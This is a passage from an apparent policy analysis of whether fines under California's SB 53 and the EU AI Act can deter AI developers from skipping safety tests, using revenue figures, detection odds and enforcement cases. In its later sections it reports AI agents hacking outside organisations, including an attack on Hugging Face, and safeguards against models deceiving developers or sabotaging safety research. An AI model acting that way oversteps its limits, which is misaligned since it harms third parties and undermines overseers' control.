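One remedy is to set the fine as a share of turnover. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers should have to enter their most capable models in a national register before release. It concludes that fixed fines for failing to register would be hard to calibrate, because both small academic teams and very rich companies have released models. A fine that a rich company would notice could bankrupt a university laboratory. The paper argues that a percentage of annual turnover keeps "a meaningful deterrent effect across the industry". It would vary the percentage with the severity and frequency of violations, and it cites the EU's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

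The EU legislature chose the same design for the AI Act and required that fines be dissuasive, which means it expected them to change what companies do.

This view is most persuasive if the gain from a breach also grows with the company. A developer might skip some tests to release a model one week earlier. If the model brings in half of the developer's revenue and the extra week's sales are pure gain, the breach is worth about 1% of annual turnover, whatever the company's size. For a developer with $1 billion in turnover, that is about $10 million, against a maximum fine of $30 million under the EU's 3% cap. For one with $100 billion, it is about $1 billion, against a maximum of $3 billion. In both cases, the maximum fine deters the breach if the chance of paying it is more than about one in three. A $1 million cap is a tenth of the smaller company's gain and a thousandth of the larger one's.

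Turnover can be a poor guide to the gain, however. City & State New York explains that the original RAISE Act used computing costs, not revenue, to decide which companies it covered because many AI developers raise billions from investors while earning little. Such a company may gain a great deal from releasing first but have very little turnover on which to base a fine. The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million for smaller providers only partly solves this. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, avoided the problem by tying its cap to the cost of training the model.

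Even McKernon and colleagues treated fines as secondary. They mainly proposed forbidding other businesses to use unregistered models, so that a developer that broke the rules would lose sales.

### A modest fine is enough, and a heavy one does damage

Supporters of the negotiated laws mostly defended them as a whole and said little about whether $1 million was the right figure. Wiener called SB 53 "very light touch" at a hearing in September 2025, and argued that if California did nothing and a disaster followed, the public reaction could stifle innovation. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, described transparency requirements to the San Francisco Public Press as "evidence-generating policy". He said nobody yet knew what harms AI would cause, so the first task was to gather information to guide later rules. Ziosi and her co-writers call SB 53 a critical first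 step that should inform later policies.

If the law's purpose is to generate evidence, the fine only has to get companies to publish their plans and report incidents honestly, which costs them much less than delaying a model. Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, told the same newspaper that technology companies are "very transactional", so even a low fine sends a message. With no financial penalty, she said, they would have no reason to comply. She was arguing that a low fine is better than none, which doesn't mean it is enough.

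To argue that the $1 million fine is enough, its defenders must show that a finding of breach would also cause other losses. The Stanford essay describes the theory behind this argument, which has long been used in securities, environmental and consumer law. Once a company has to publish what it does, investors can withdraw their money, customers can leave, and shareholders can demand reform, all without much action by the state. The essay rejects the theory for AI, partly because financial disclosure rules did not prevent the crash of 2008. But such losses could deter a developer if they were large enough. Suppose the developer that gains $20 million by skipping a test, with a one-in-ten chance of a penalty, expected a finding of breach to lose it $200 million of business. Its expected loss would be $20.1 million, only $100,000 of it from the fine, and it would run the test.

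The same defenders can argue that a much larger fine would make companies less willing to look for dangers. Ramakrishnan makes this argument about lawsuits for damages in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which worries him because society relies heavily on developers to discover those risks.

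Fines could also discourage developers from investigating dangers. Suppose a developer suspects that its new model could help someone design a dangerous virus. If it does not investigate, it estimates a 2% chance of a later penalty. If it investigates, confirms the danger and releases the model anyway, its own records raise that chance to 40%. With a $1 million penalty, confirming the danger adds $380,000 to its expected penalties. With a $500 million penalty, it adds $190 million, so a company that intends to release the model whatever it finds has a strong reason not to investigate. This concern is more serious in the American states, which let developers decide what to test for, than in the EU, which requires evaluations. A larger penalty would also give developers more reason to keep their frameworks vague.

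Other critics think that even the existing duties cost too much. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that SB 53 would burden AI companies excessively, while Anthropic praised the bill. Neil Chilson argued in *More on SB 53*, published in his technology-policy newsletter before the bill passed, that its costs outweighed its benefits for companies of every size. He objected that the bill seemed to require a developer to publish a new report when an unconnected person substantially modified its model, so a developer could be fined over a change it didn't know about. He also expected the rules on whistleblowers' reports to create records that plaintiffs' lawyers could use, and companies to protect themselves with box-ticking compliance. If he is right, making the fine a hundred times larger would mostly increase the effort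 companies waste.

### No fine is large enough

Some developers may be competing for a market worth far more than any fine. If skipping safety work raised a company's chance of winning a $1 trillion market by one percentage point, the gain would be $10 billion on average. If the chance of being fined were one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $100 billion to deter the company, and few companies could pay that. The possible harm also exceeds any company's assets. People who find this argument convincing want testing rules enforced by something other than fines.

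The proposal that attracted most attention in late 2026 was strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) connects the growing interest to a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their developers' control. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, had been arguing for strict liability for longer. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. People who do these things must already pay for the injuries they cause, however careful they were, because the activities are uncommon and remain dangerous even when done carefully. Deven Desai of the Georgia Institute of Technology, in Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI*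 (2026), applies an English judgment of 1868, which held that someone who keeps a thing likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage when it does. He thinks lawyers could use this principle against a company that loses control of a model it meant to keep isolated.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School points out that judges and juries in a negligence case might have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care was. Under strict liability they would not have to. The developer would also have a reason to invest in any safeguard that cost less than the harm it prevented, including safeguards that legislators had not anticipated. A fine for departing from a framework gives no such reason, since a company can comply fully with a poor framework.

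Tsalidis, who had defended even a low fine in 2025, wrote a model law on these lines the following summer. The bill, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make developers of models above 10^26 operations strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, which the institute considers impossible when only the developer has access to the evidence. Several developers behind one model would be jointly liable, and none could use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms. A company that released a model's weights would remain responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill also includes civil penalties, so liability would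 add to fines rather than replace them.

Courts might not impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts would do so if they see AI as socially useful, but he thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing. Porcaro concedes that strict liability has traditionally covered physical harm and not stolen data, and Desai concedes that it excludes activities in common use. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work and could curtail open-source AI.

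A deeper difficulty is that a developer held strictly liable for a $1 trillion disaster would probably be unable to pay (the judgment-proof problem). Gabriel Weil's answer is to let people sue over smaller disasters that are "nearly catastrophic", a proposal discussed in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil also calls for wider use of punitive damages, which are awards beyond what the victim lost. If there were 1,000 near-disasters for every $1 trillion disaster, for example, charging an extra $1 billion for each near-disaster would make developers pay for the full risk in sums they could afford. This works only if near-disasters usually happen before a full disaster does, and if courts can estimate how close each one came to being a full disaster.

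Ramakrishnan concludes instead that the weaknesses of liability make regulation in advance "urgently required", with the government or neutral experts checking that developers are examining and reducing the risks. He prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that risky activity brings to other people, but he thinks no change in liability rules can remove the incentive not to investigate. Congress has considered similar regulation. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Blocking a release takes away the company's gain from it, so the company's size no longer matters. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including the state fines.

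Several senators from both parties have also pushed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal liability would matter most if it reached individual managers, because they would have to serve any prison sentence themselves.

### The questions that divide them

Most of these disagreements come down to five questions, which are largely about facts.

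- How much does a developer gain from a breach? OpenAI said in August 2026 that stronger security for testing and training had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports. If a skipped test saves a few hundred thousand dollars, the American caps may be enough. If it saves a week of sales, only a fine tied to turnover comes close, and if it could decide who dominates the industry, no fine does.
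- How likely is it that someone discovers the breach, the state proves it and the company pays? At a chance of one in two, a 3% fine deters a breach worth up to 1.5% of turnover. At one in a hundred, it deters only breaches worth less than 0.03%.
- How do companies respond when fines rise? They might test more, or they might promise less, investigate less and treat the fine as a business expense.
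- What else does a finding of breach cost? The case for a modest cap depends on customers, investors, staff or courts imposing losses many times larger than the fine.
- Does rivalry change the calculation? A developer that expects its competitors to skip tests has more to lose by running its own, but one that expects the law to bind them too may find it easier to wait.

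## How the fines compare with revenues and with the gain from a breach

By the end of October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had annualized revenue of about $81 billion. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, about every six and a half minutes. But a fine deters a breach when it exceeds the gain from the breach divided by the chance of a penalty, regardless of the developer's revenue.

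Revenue still matters because the EU's maximum fine depends on it and because it helps to show what a few weeks of extra sales are worth.

### What the companies earn

The $81 billion is a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it calculates this figure from 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Because the company has grown so fast, its recorded revenue is much lower, at $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months. Its revenue for all of 2025 was about $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' account of a draft filing, cited in Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026).

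The figures for OpenAI come from press reports. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, up from $3.7 billion the year before. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts its latest annualized revenue at about $50 billion. Some earlier articles gave about $70 billion, and Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the drop partly to a different accounting treatment. The lower figure fits better with OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, reported in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

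Google's parent company, Alphabet, is far larger than either. It had revenue of $402.8 billion and net income of $132.2 billion in 2025, according to the business news site Verdict.

| | Revenue in 2025 | 3% of that revenue | Latest yearly rate | Time to take in $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion | $138 million | $81 billion (October 2026) | 6.5 minutes |
| OpenAI | $13.1 billion | $392 million | $50 billion (November 2026) | 10.5 minutes |
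| Alphabet | $402.8 billion | $12.1 billion | $402.8 billion (2025) | 1.3 minutes |

All three companies could pay the sums in the third column, so inability to pay is unlikely to be the reason if fines of this size fail to deter them. Anthropic ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its operations generated another $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited documents (Zitron, 2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*), so $392 million equals about four days of its spending that year. For Alphabet, $12.1 billion is a little under five weeks of profit.

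### Why the EU maximum lags behind growth

The European Commission could not have fined Anthropic $2.43 billion (three per cent of $81 billion) in 2026, because it has to use the provider's turnover in "the preceding financial year". Article 101 does not specify what that year must precede, but under a similar phrase in EU competition law it is normally the year before the decision to fine. For a decision in 2026, the Commission would therefore use turnover from 2025.

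Using the run rate from the end of 2025 would also give the wrong maximum fine. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter article from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's run rate at $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $9 billion at the end. Three per cent of $9 billion is $270 million. But Anthropic reached that rate only at the end of the year, and its revenue for the whole year was about half of $9 billion. The maximum fine was actually $138 million, or 0.17% of its run rate in October 2026.

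A fine decided in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third, its total for the year will be about $50 billion and its maximum fine about $1.5 billion. The Commission's maximum fine for the same breach would then be roughly eleven times as high on 1 January 2027 as on 31 December 2026. If OpenAI keeps up its November pace, it should take in about $22.5 billion in the second half of 2026 alone, which would put its maximum fine above $675 million.

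The lower figures for 2025 will probably never matter. The European Commission gained the power to fine these companies only in August 2026, and its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), give a provider at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

Under the same rules, the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ends. Each formal step in its investigation, such as a request for documents, restarts that period. The outer limit is ten years plus any time the case spends in court. A company could therefore skip an evaluation in 2026 and receive a fine in 2031 based on its turnover in 2030.

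This delay makes the EU cap a stronger deterrent to a growing company. The gain from the skipped evaluation depends on the size of the business in 2026, while the maximum fine grows with the company until the Commission decides. A provider that expects its turnover to double before then should expect the maximum to double as well. A company whose sales are collapsing could expect the maximum to fall, and might gain by prolonging the case.

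### Whether Alphabet's whole turnover counts

Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly all their revenue from AI, while Alphabet earns most of its revenue from advertising. Several companies within Alphabet's group could in principle develop or sell an AI model. Alphabet's maximum fine of $12.1 billion assumes that the Commission may count the whole group's turnover.

Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers" but does not specify whether that includes the rest of a provider's corporate group. The Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name (Future of Life Institute, annotated copy of the Act). The procedural rules of July 2026 do not define turnover either. If a subsidiary with $2 billion in sales were the provider and only its own sales counted, the maximum fine would be $60 million, about one two-hundredth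 of the group figure.

The Commission would have a good argument for counting the whole group's revenue. Otherwise any large company could reduce its maximum fine by moving its models into a small subsidiary, and the fine could hardly be "dissuasive" as the Act requires. EU competition law already treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking when calculating fines. A defence lawyer would answer that Article 101 refers to the provider, not the undertaking, and that courts should read a penalty clause narrowly. The dispute would matter less if Google were the provider and its subsidiaries' sales counted, since Google brings in almost all of Alphabet's revenue.

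### What a developer might gain by skipping the tests

Developers rarely publish what a full round of testing for dangerous capabilities costs, so any estimate has to start from assumptions. A developer that skips the round saves the cost of the tests, and it may also be able to release the model sooner. The profit from an earlier release is roughly

added yearly revenue × (weeks saved ÷ 52) × profit margin

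The added revenue is only what the new model brings in beyond what the older models would have earned. Counting all of its sales would exaggerate the gain, because many customers would have kept paying for the older models during the delay. The table gives a low and a high case for a company like Anthropic.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the tests (assumption) | $2 million | $50 million |
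| Yearly revenue the new model adds (assumption) | $2 billion | $18 billion |
| Weeks saved (assumption) | 1 | 4 |
| Profit margin on the added revenue (assumption) | 15% | 40% |
| Profit from earlier release | $6 million | $554 million |
| Total gain, rounded | $8 million | $600 million |

In the low case, 20 people work on the tests for four weeks at $10,000 each a week, and computing and outside testers cost another $1.2 million. Most of the work overlaps with other preparations, so the tests delay the release by only a week. In the high case, 100 people work for eight weeks at $20,000 each a week, computing and laboratory studies cost another $34 million, and the tests delay the release by four weeks. The high case's total of $50 million would be less than 1% of the $7.33 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in 2025.

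The $2 billion assumes a modest upgrade, worth about 2.5% of Anthropic's run rate. The $18 billion comes from the first quarter of 2026, when the run rate more than tripled from $9 billion. You and Bye suggest that the surge may have come from coding agents reaching a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The high case attributes the whole surge to one model, which is generous because customers were also still discovering what earlier models could do.

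The low case assumes a profit margin of 15%. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, the share of revenue left after most running costs, was 19% in the second quarter of 2026. However, its costs rose sharply in the third quarter. The high case assumes 40% because some running costs, such as research, do not rise when a finished model goes on sale a month early.

However, a developer that is short of computing power may earn less from an early release than either margin implies. If its chips are already busy, the new model takes some capacity from the old one, or the company has to rent more at short notice. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Extra sales in such a quarter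 might add very little profit.

The gain could also exceed the high case. Press reports before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing gave a target valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. If a month's delay just before a listing lowered a $1.5 trillion valuation by 0.1%, the owners would lose $1.5 billion. The estimate of the gain also leaves out customers the company wins permanently from a slower rival.

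Time saved accounts for more than 90% of the gain from a breach in the high case. A developer could therefore cut the cost of obeying the law far more by planning its tests early and running them alongside its other work than by finding a cheaper laboratory.

### Comparing the gain with the fines

The next table shows how likely the maximum fine must be to deter each breach. Alphabet's gains from each breach are assumed to be the same as Anthropic's.

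| Maximum fine | Gain of $8 million | Gain of $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California, one violation) | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| $138 million (EU, Anthropic's turnover in 2025) | About 6% | Cannot deter |
| $1.5 billion (EU, Anthropic's estimated turnover in 2026) | About 0.5% | 40% |
| $12.1 billion (EU, Alphabet's turnover in 2025) | Less than 0.1% | About 5% |

A single American penalty is too small to deter a breach, even in the low case and even if punishment is certain. If California, New York and Illinois all punished the same lapse as a later violation, the combined $7 million would also be too small, but slightly different assumptions would reverse that result.

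The European maximum can deter the low-case breach even if the chance of being fined is very low. In the high case, the result depends heavily on the year and the company. These fines are also the maximums for the gravest infringements. If the Commission fined Anthropic a tenth of $1.5 billion, the chance of being fined would have to be just over 5% to deter the low-case breach, and the fine could not deter the high-case one.

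The American caps are better suited to small lapses. Suppose a developer saves $20,000 of staff time by sending the state a risk summary late. A $1 million penalty deters that if the chance of paying it exceeds 2%. Skipping a single test that costs $300,000 and causes no delay is an intermediate case, since the chance would have to exceed 30%.

### Breaking a promise or rewriting it

A developer can sometimes gain from skipping a test without breaking the law. SB 53 lets a developer revise its own framework, so a company that no longer wants to run a promised test can remove the promise.

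Suppose that a developer would gain $8 million by leaving out the test, and that rewriting the promise in its framework would cost $3 million in legal work, difficult conversations with customers, and staff resignations. Before any fine, breaking the promise leaves the company only $3 million better off than rewriting it. With a one-in-ten chance of a penalty, a fine above $30 million would be enough to make it rewrite the promise instead.

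The public would still not get the test. If California raised its maximum to $1 billion, the expected penalty would be $100 million, but the company could avoid all of it by spending $3 million on the rewrite. If r is the cost of rewriting, the developer runs the test only when

g < pF and g < r

Under the existing cap, the expected penalty for one violation is $100,000, so this developer would break its promise unless rewriting the framework cost less than that. A larger fine would at least make the decision public, because the company would rewrite the framework instead and have to publish and explain the change. Customers could ask about the missing test, and legislators could decide whether to require it by law.

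The cost of rewriting depends mostly on who objects. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its listing documents that many employees joined for its safety mission, and that morale could fall and staff could leave if they come to feel the company is not living up to those values. If abandoning a test led ten senior researchers to resign and each cost $1 million to replace, the rewrite would cost $10 million, which is more than the low-case gain of $8 million but a small fraction of $600 million.

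SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a change to its framework, so a developer could apparently change the framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. It would be taking some legal risk, because the old promise would still be on its website in the meantime, and the state could argue that leaving it there was a misleading statement about compliance. A change made after the release would not excuse a breach that had already happened. The new version would still have to cover the law's ten required topics.

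This loophole is narrower in the EU because the Act itself requires evaluations, although a provider can still argue about what a state-of-the-art evaluation involves.

### How many violations a skipped test would be

California's $1 million maximum applies to each violation, so a court could impose a much larger total if it found many violations. For example, the state sued Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson* records that the trial court found 153,351 violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of its False Advertising Law. The court set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, or almost $344 million in total.

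The court had counted each misleading set of instructions and each marketing communication as a violation. Ethicon proposed counting days instead, or basing the number on how often patients needed another operation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued in a supporting brief that violations should depend on the consumers a company advertised to, not on the number of communications.

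In 2022 the California Court of Appeal upheld the count of violations for written material. Ethicon had aimed the material at doctors and likely patients, and each item gave the company an opportunity for gain. The court removed the penalties for sales visits, meals and health fairs because the state had not shown what anyone said there. That left 241,630 violations and penalties of about $302 million. In February 2023 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which made the penalty final, according to *California Attorney General’s Victory in Mesh Case Becomes Final*, from the National Association of Attorneys General.

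The judges relied partly on a 1979 case, *People v. Superior Court (Olson)*, about an estate agent who placed a misleading advertisement in Southern California newspapers. Prosecutors wanted to base the number of violations on the newspapers' circulation. The court refused, because the *Los Angeles Times* alone could have led to a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each law, which would have violated the constitutional right to due process. It suggested counting at least one violation for each publication, plus one for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it, so that the number was reasonably related to the gain or the opportunity for gain.

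A court applying SB 53 to a skipped round of tests would have several possible counts:

- It could treat the failure to follow the framework as one violation, with a maximum of $1 million.
- If the developer released four versions of the model without the tests, it could count four, for $4 million.
- It could count each day of sale, which over six months would come to about $182 million.
- If the developer had also sent customers a false assurance that the tests took place, it could count each message. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that spend at least $100,000 a year, so one message to each could in theory bring $11.9 billion.

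The fourth total would probably fail for the same reason as the one in *Olson*. The mesh case supports counting messages only where a company has made false statements, so it is less useful when a developer silently leaves out a test. The law firm Steptoe's examples of SB 53 violations are failures to publish or update a framework, make a required disclosure, or submit an incident report, and each looks more like one omission than thousands.

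The size of the maximum penalty is another reason to expect a court to count few violations. The two consumer laws allow at most $2,500 per violation, so a court has to count many to reach a sum that a large company would notice. SB 53 allows up to $1 million, 400 times as much, and the legislature cut that maximum from $10 million. A judge may doubt that the same legislature meant to allow $182 million for one skipped round of tests.

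SB 53 sets no minimum penalty per violation, so even a large number of violations may not produce a large total. A judge who counted 182 days of violations and charged $50,000 for each day would impose $9.1 million. The principle in *Olson* could also keep the total low. A court may think a penalty close to the company's gain is fair, but such a penalty deters only if the company is certain to pay it.

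A developer deciding whether to skip the tests would have to guess how many violations a court will count. Suppose it puts the chance of one violation at 70%, of four at 25% and of 182 at 5%, and assumes the maximum penalty for each violation. The average penalty would then be about $10.8 million, most of it from the 5% chance that the court counts violations by the day. To deter the low-case breach, the chance that California finds the breach, proves it and collects the penalty would have to be about three in four.

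## How likely a breach is to be found, proved and punished

Three in four would be an exceptionally high chance of punishment, because several steps have to succeed. Someone has to notice the breach, an authority has to investigate and prove it, and a court, or in the EU the Commission, has to impose a penalty that survives any appeal. *Detecting Cartels*, a chapter on how economists help to find secret price-fixing, divides the work into screening, verification and prosecution. The detection probability is the product of the chances at each step, so it falls quickly even when each step looks likely to succeed. The chances in this table are invented.

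| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeeded | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the breach | 50% | 50% |
| An authority investigates | 50% | 25% |
| The authority proves the breach | 60% | 15% |
| A court or the Commission imposes a penalty | 80% | 12% |
| The penalty survives appeal | 90% | 10.8% |

On these numbers, the developer would escape punishment about nine times in ten. Skipping the round of tests gains a company like Anthropic $8 million, so the penalty would have to exceed $74 million to deter it. The high-case breach gains $600 million, so the penalty would have to exceed $5.6 billion, more than three times the estimated EU maximum for Anthropic in 2027. Even with a 90% chance of success at every step, the overall chance of punishment would be only 59%.

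Each figure in the table is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps did. Authorities tend to investigate the clearest cases, which are also the easiest to prove, so a company that instead used the chance of proving an average breach would underestimate its overall chance of being punished.

Delay weakens a fine's deterrent effect. If the company discounts future money at 15% a year, as a fast-growing company might, a $100 million fine due in five years deters it about as much as a $50 million fine due today.

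### What fraud and price-fixing cases suggest

The AI laws are too new to have a measurable rate of punishment. Rates for other corporate wrongdoing are also hard to measure, since a breach that nobody finds leaves no record. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) addresses this problem by studying companies that had to hire new auditors when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. Regulators, investors and journalists also looked at these companies much more closely, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, and three times as much fraud came to light there as at other companies.

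If the two groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it, ordinary scrutiny was catching one fraud in three. That is an upper limit, because if the extra scrutiny exposed only 80%, ordinary scrutiny was catching about 27%. The estimate also depends on what counts as fraud, and ranged from 29% to 52% across four measures of misconduct. Andersen's clients may have been more dishonest than other companies, but the results held up when the researchers allowed for differences such as industry.

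*Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) estimated the chance of catching a price-fixing cartel from how long cartels lasted. If the authorities caught 15% of surviving cartels each year, for example, and cartels ended in no other way, the average cartel would last between six and seven years. The paper used the durations of cartels in US Department of Justice cases to put the chance of a federal indictment in any given year at no more than 13% to 17%. Combe, Monnier and Legal later estimated about 13% for the European Commission, using 86 convictions between 1969 and 2007.

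Both samples contain only cartels that the authorities caught, which may have lasted a shorter or longer time than those that went undetected. Later work found that this bias was modest.

If price-fixers have a 15% chance of being caught each year, they have a 56% chance of being caught within five years. The authorities probably have fewer opportunities to detect a skipped test. Price-fixers have to keep coordinating, and any of them can confess, whereas a developer skips a test once and may replace the model a few months later. After that, few outsiders have any reason to study the old model's paperwork.

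The fraud figure mostly covers the chance that someone notices, and the cartel figure covers only the steps up to indictment, so neither is a full detection probability. Lowering the chance of noticing in the table to one in three would reduce the total to about 7%. One in three seems a more reasonable guess than 50% or more for breaches that happen out of public view, although the press watches AI developers much more closely than it watches most companies.

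*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined every reported fraud case at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that detection depended less on investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission than on employees, journalists and industry regulators. People were more likely to come forward if they had inside information or could earn a reward. Employees of an AI developer have inside information, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation but doesn't pay them for coming forward.

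### What happened to the first accusations in California

SB 53 gives the state no routine way to check whether a developer follows its framework. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. So far the most detailed public accusations have come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that compares what developers promise with what they publish.

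The Midas Project's accusation of February 2026 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had "High" cybersecurity capability, so as a precaution it treated the model as its first at that level. According to the Midas Project, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had found no such ability in its tests.

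OpenAI also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, Nolan reported. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, experts again questioned the same kind of safeguard, this time for models in large-scale internal use.

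In September, the Midas Project made the second accusation, claiming that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published a new compliance framework in May that sets out tiers of risk. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project objects that that framework does not cover loss of control, in which a developer can no longer direct or shut down a model.

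The state and OpenAI could each rely on the wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company says it will put the results of its risk assessments in the transparency reports that SB 53 requires. But it promises to estimate risks by tier only "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory". The state could point to several releases for which OpenAI published no tier. OpenAI could answer that it had assessed the risks in another way and had never promised to publish a tier every time.

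Anyone who reads a system card, the safety document that comes with a release, can see whether it contains a tier, so the breach, if it is one, was almost certain to be noticed. However, the vague wording makes it hard to prove. If the chance of noticing in the table rose to 100% and the chance of proof fell to 30%, the combined chance would still be 10.8%.

Other breaches would be hard to notice. In February 2026 Google released an update of its Deep Think model that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said Deep Think was running on. In its framework, Google promises a new evaluation after a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's own tracking, that Google first told the group its existing evaluations applied and later said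 it had also run additional ones. Outsiders could not tell whether the additional ones met the framework's standard without access to Google's records.

The official response has centred on the attack on Hugging Face. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of it in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The office was also monitoring more broadly whether AI companies were obeying California law. The state later sued OpenAI, but the caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is true, a developer can obstruct a case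 even after the state has started investigating.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

European enforcement begins with talks between the AI Office and providers. In the year before it could impose fines, the Office discussed with providers how they assessed and reduced risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases in which the dialogues are not enough. Regular talks could help the Office notice problems early. They also give a provider time to correct a breach before being fined, which is good for safety but lowers the expected penalty for the original breach.

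The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, sees the requests as a sign that the Office expected companies to have their documents ready (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to evaluate models and reduce risks. More than 30 providers received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models. The Office also opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other companies' models.

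OpenAI and Anthropic faced closer questioning because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Formal requests matter because the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring one or answering it incorrectly, and either breach would be much easier to prove than a poor evaluation.

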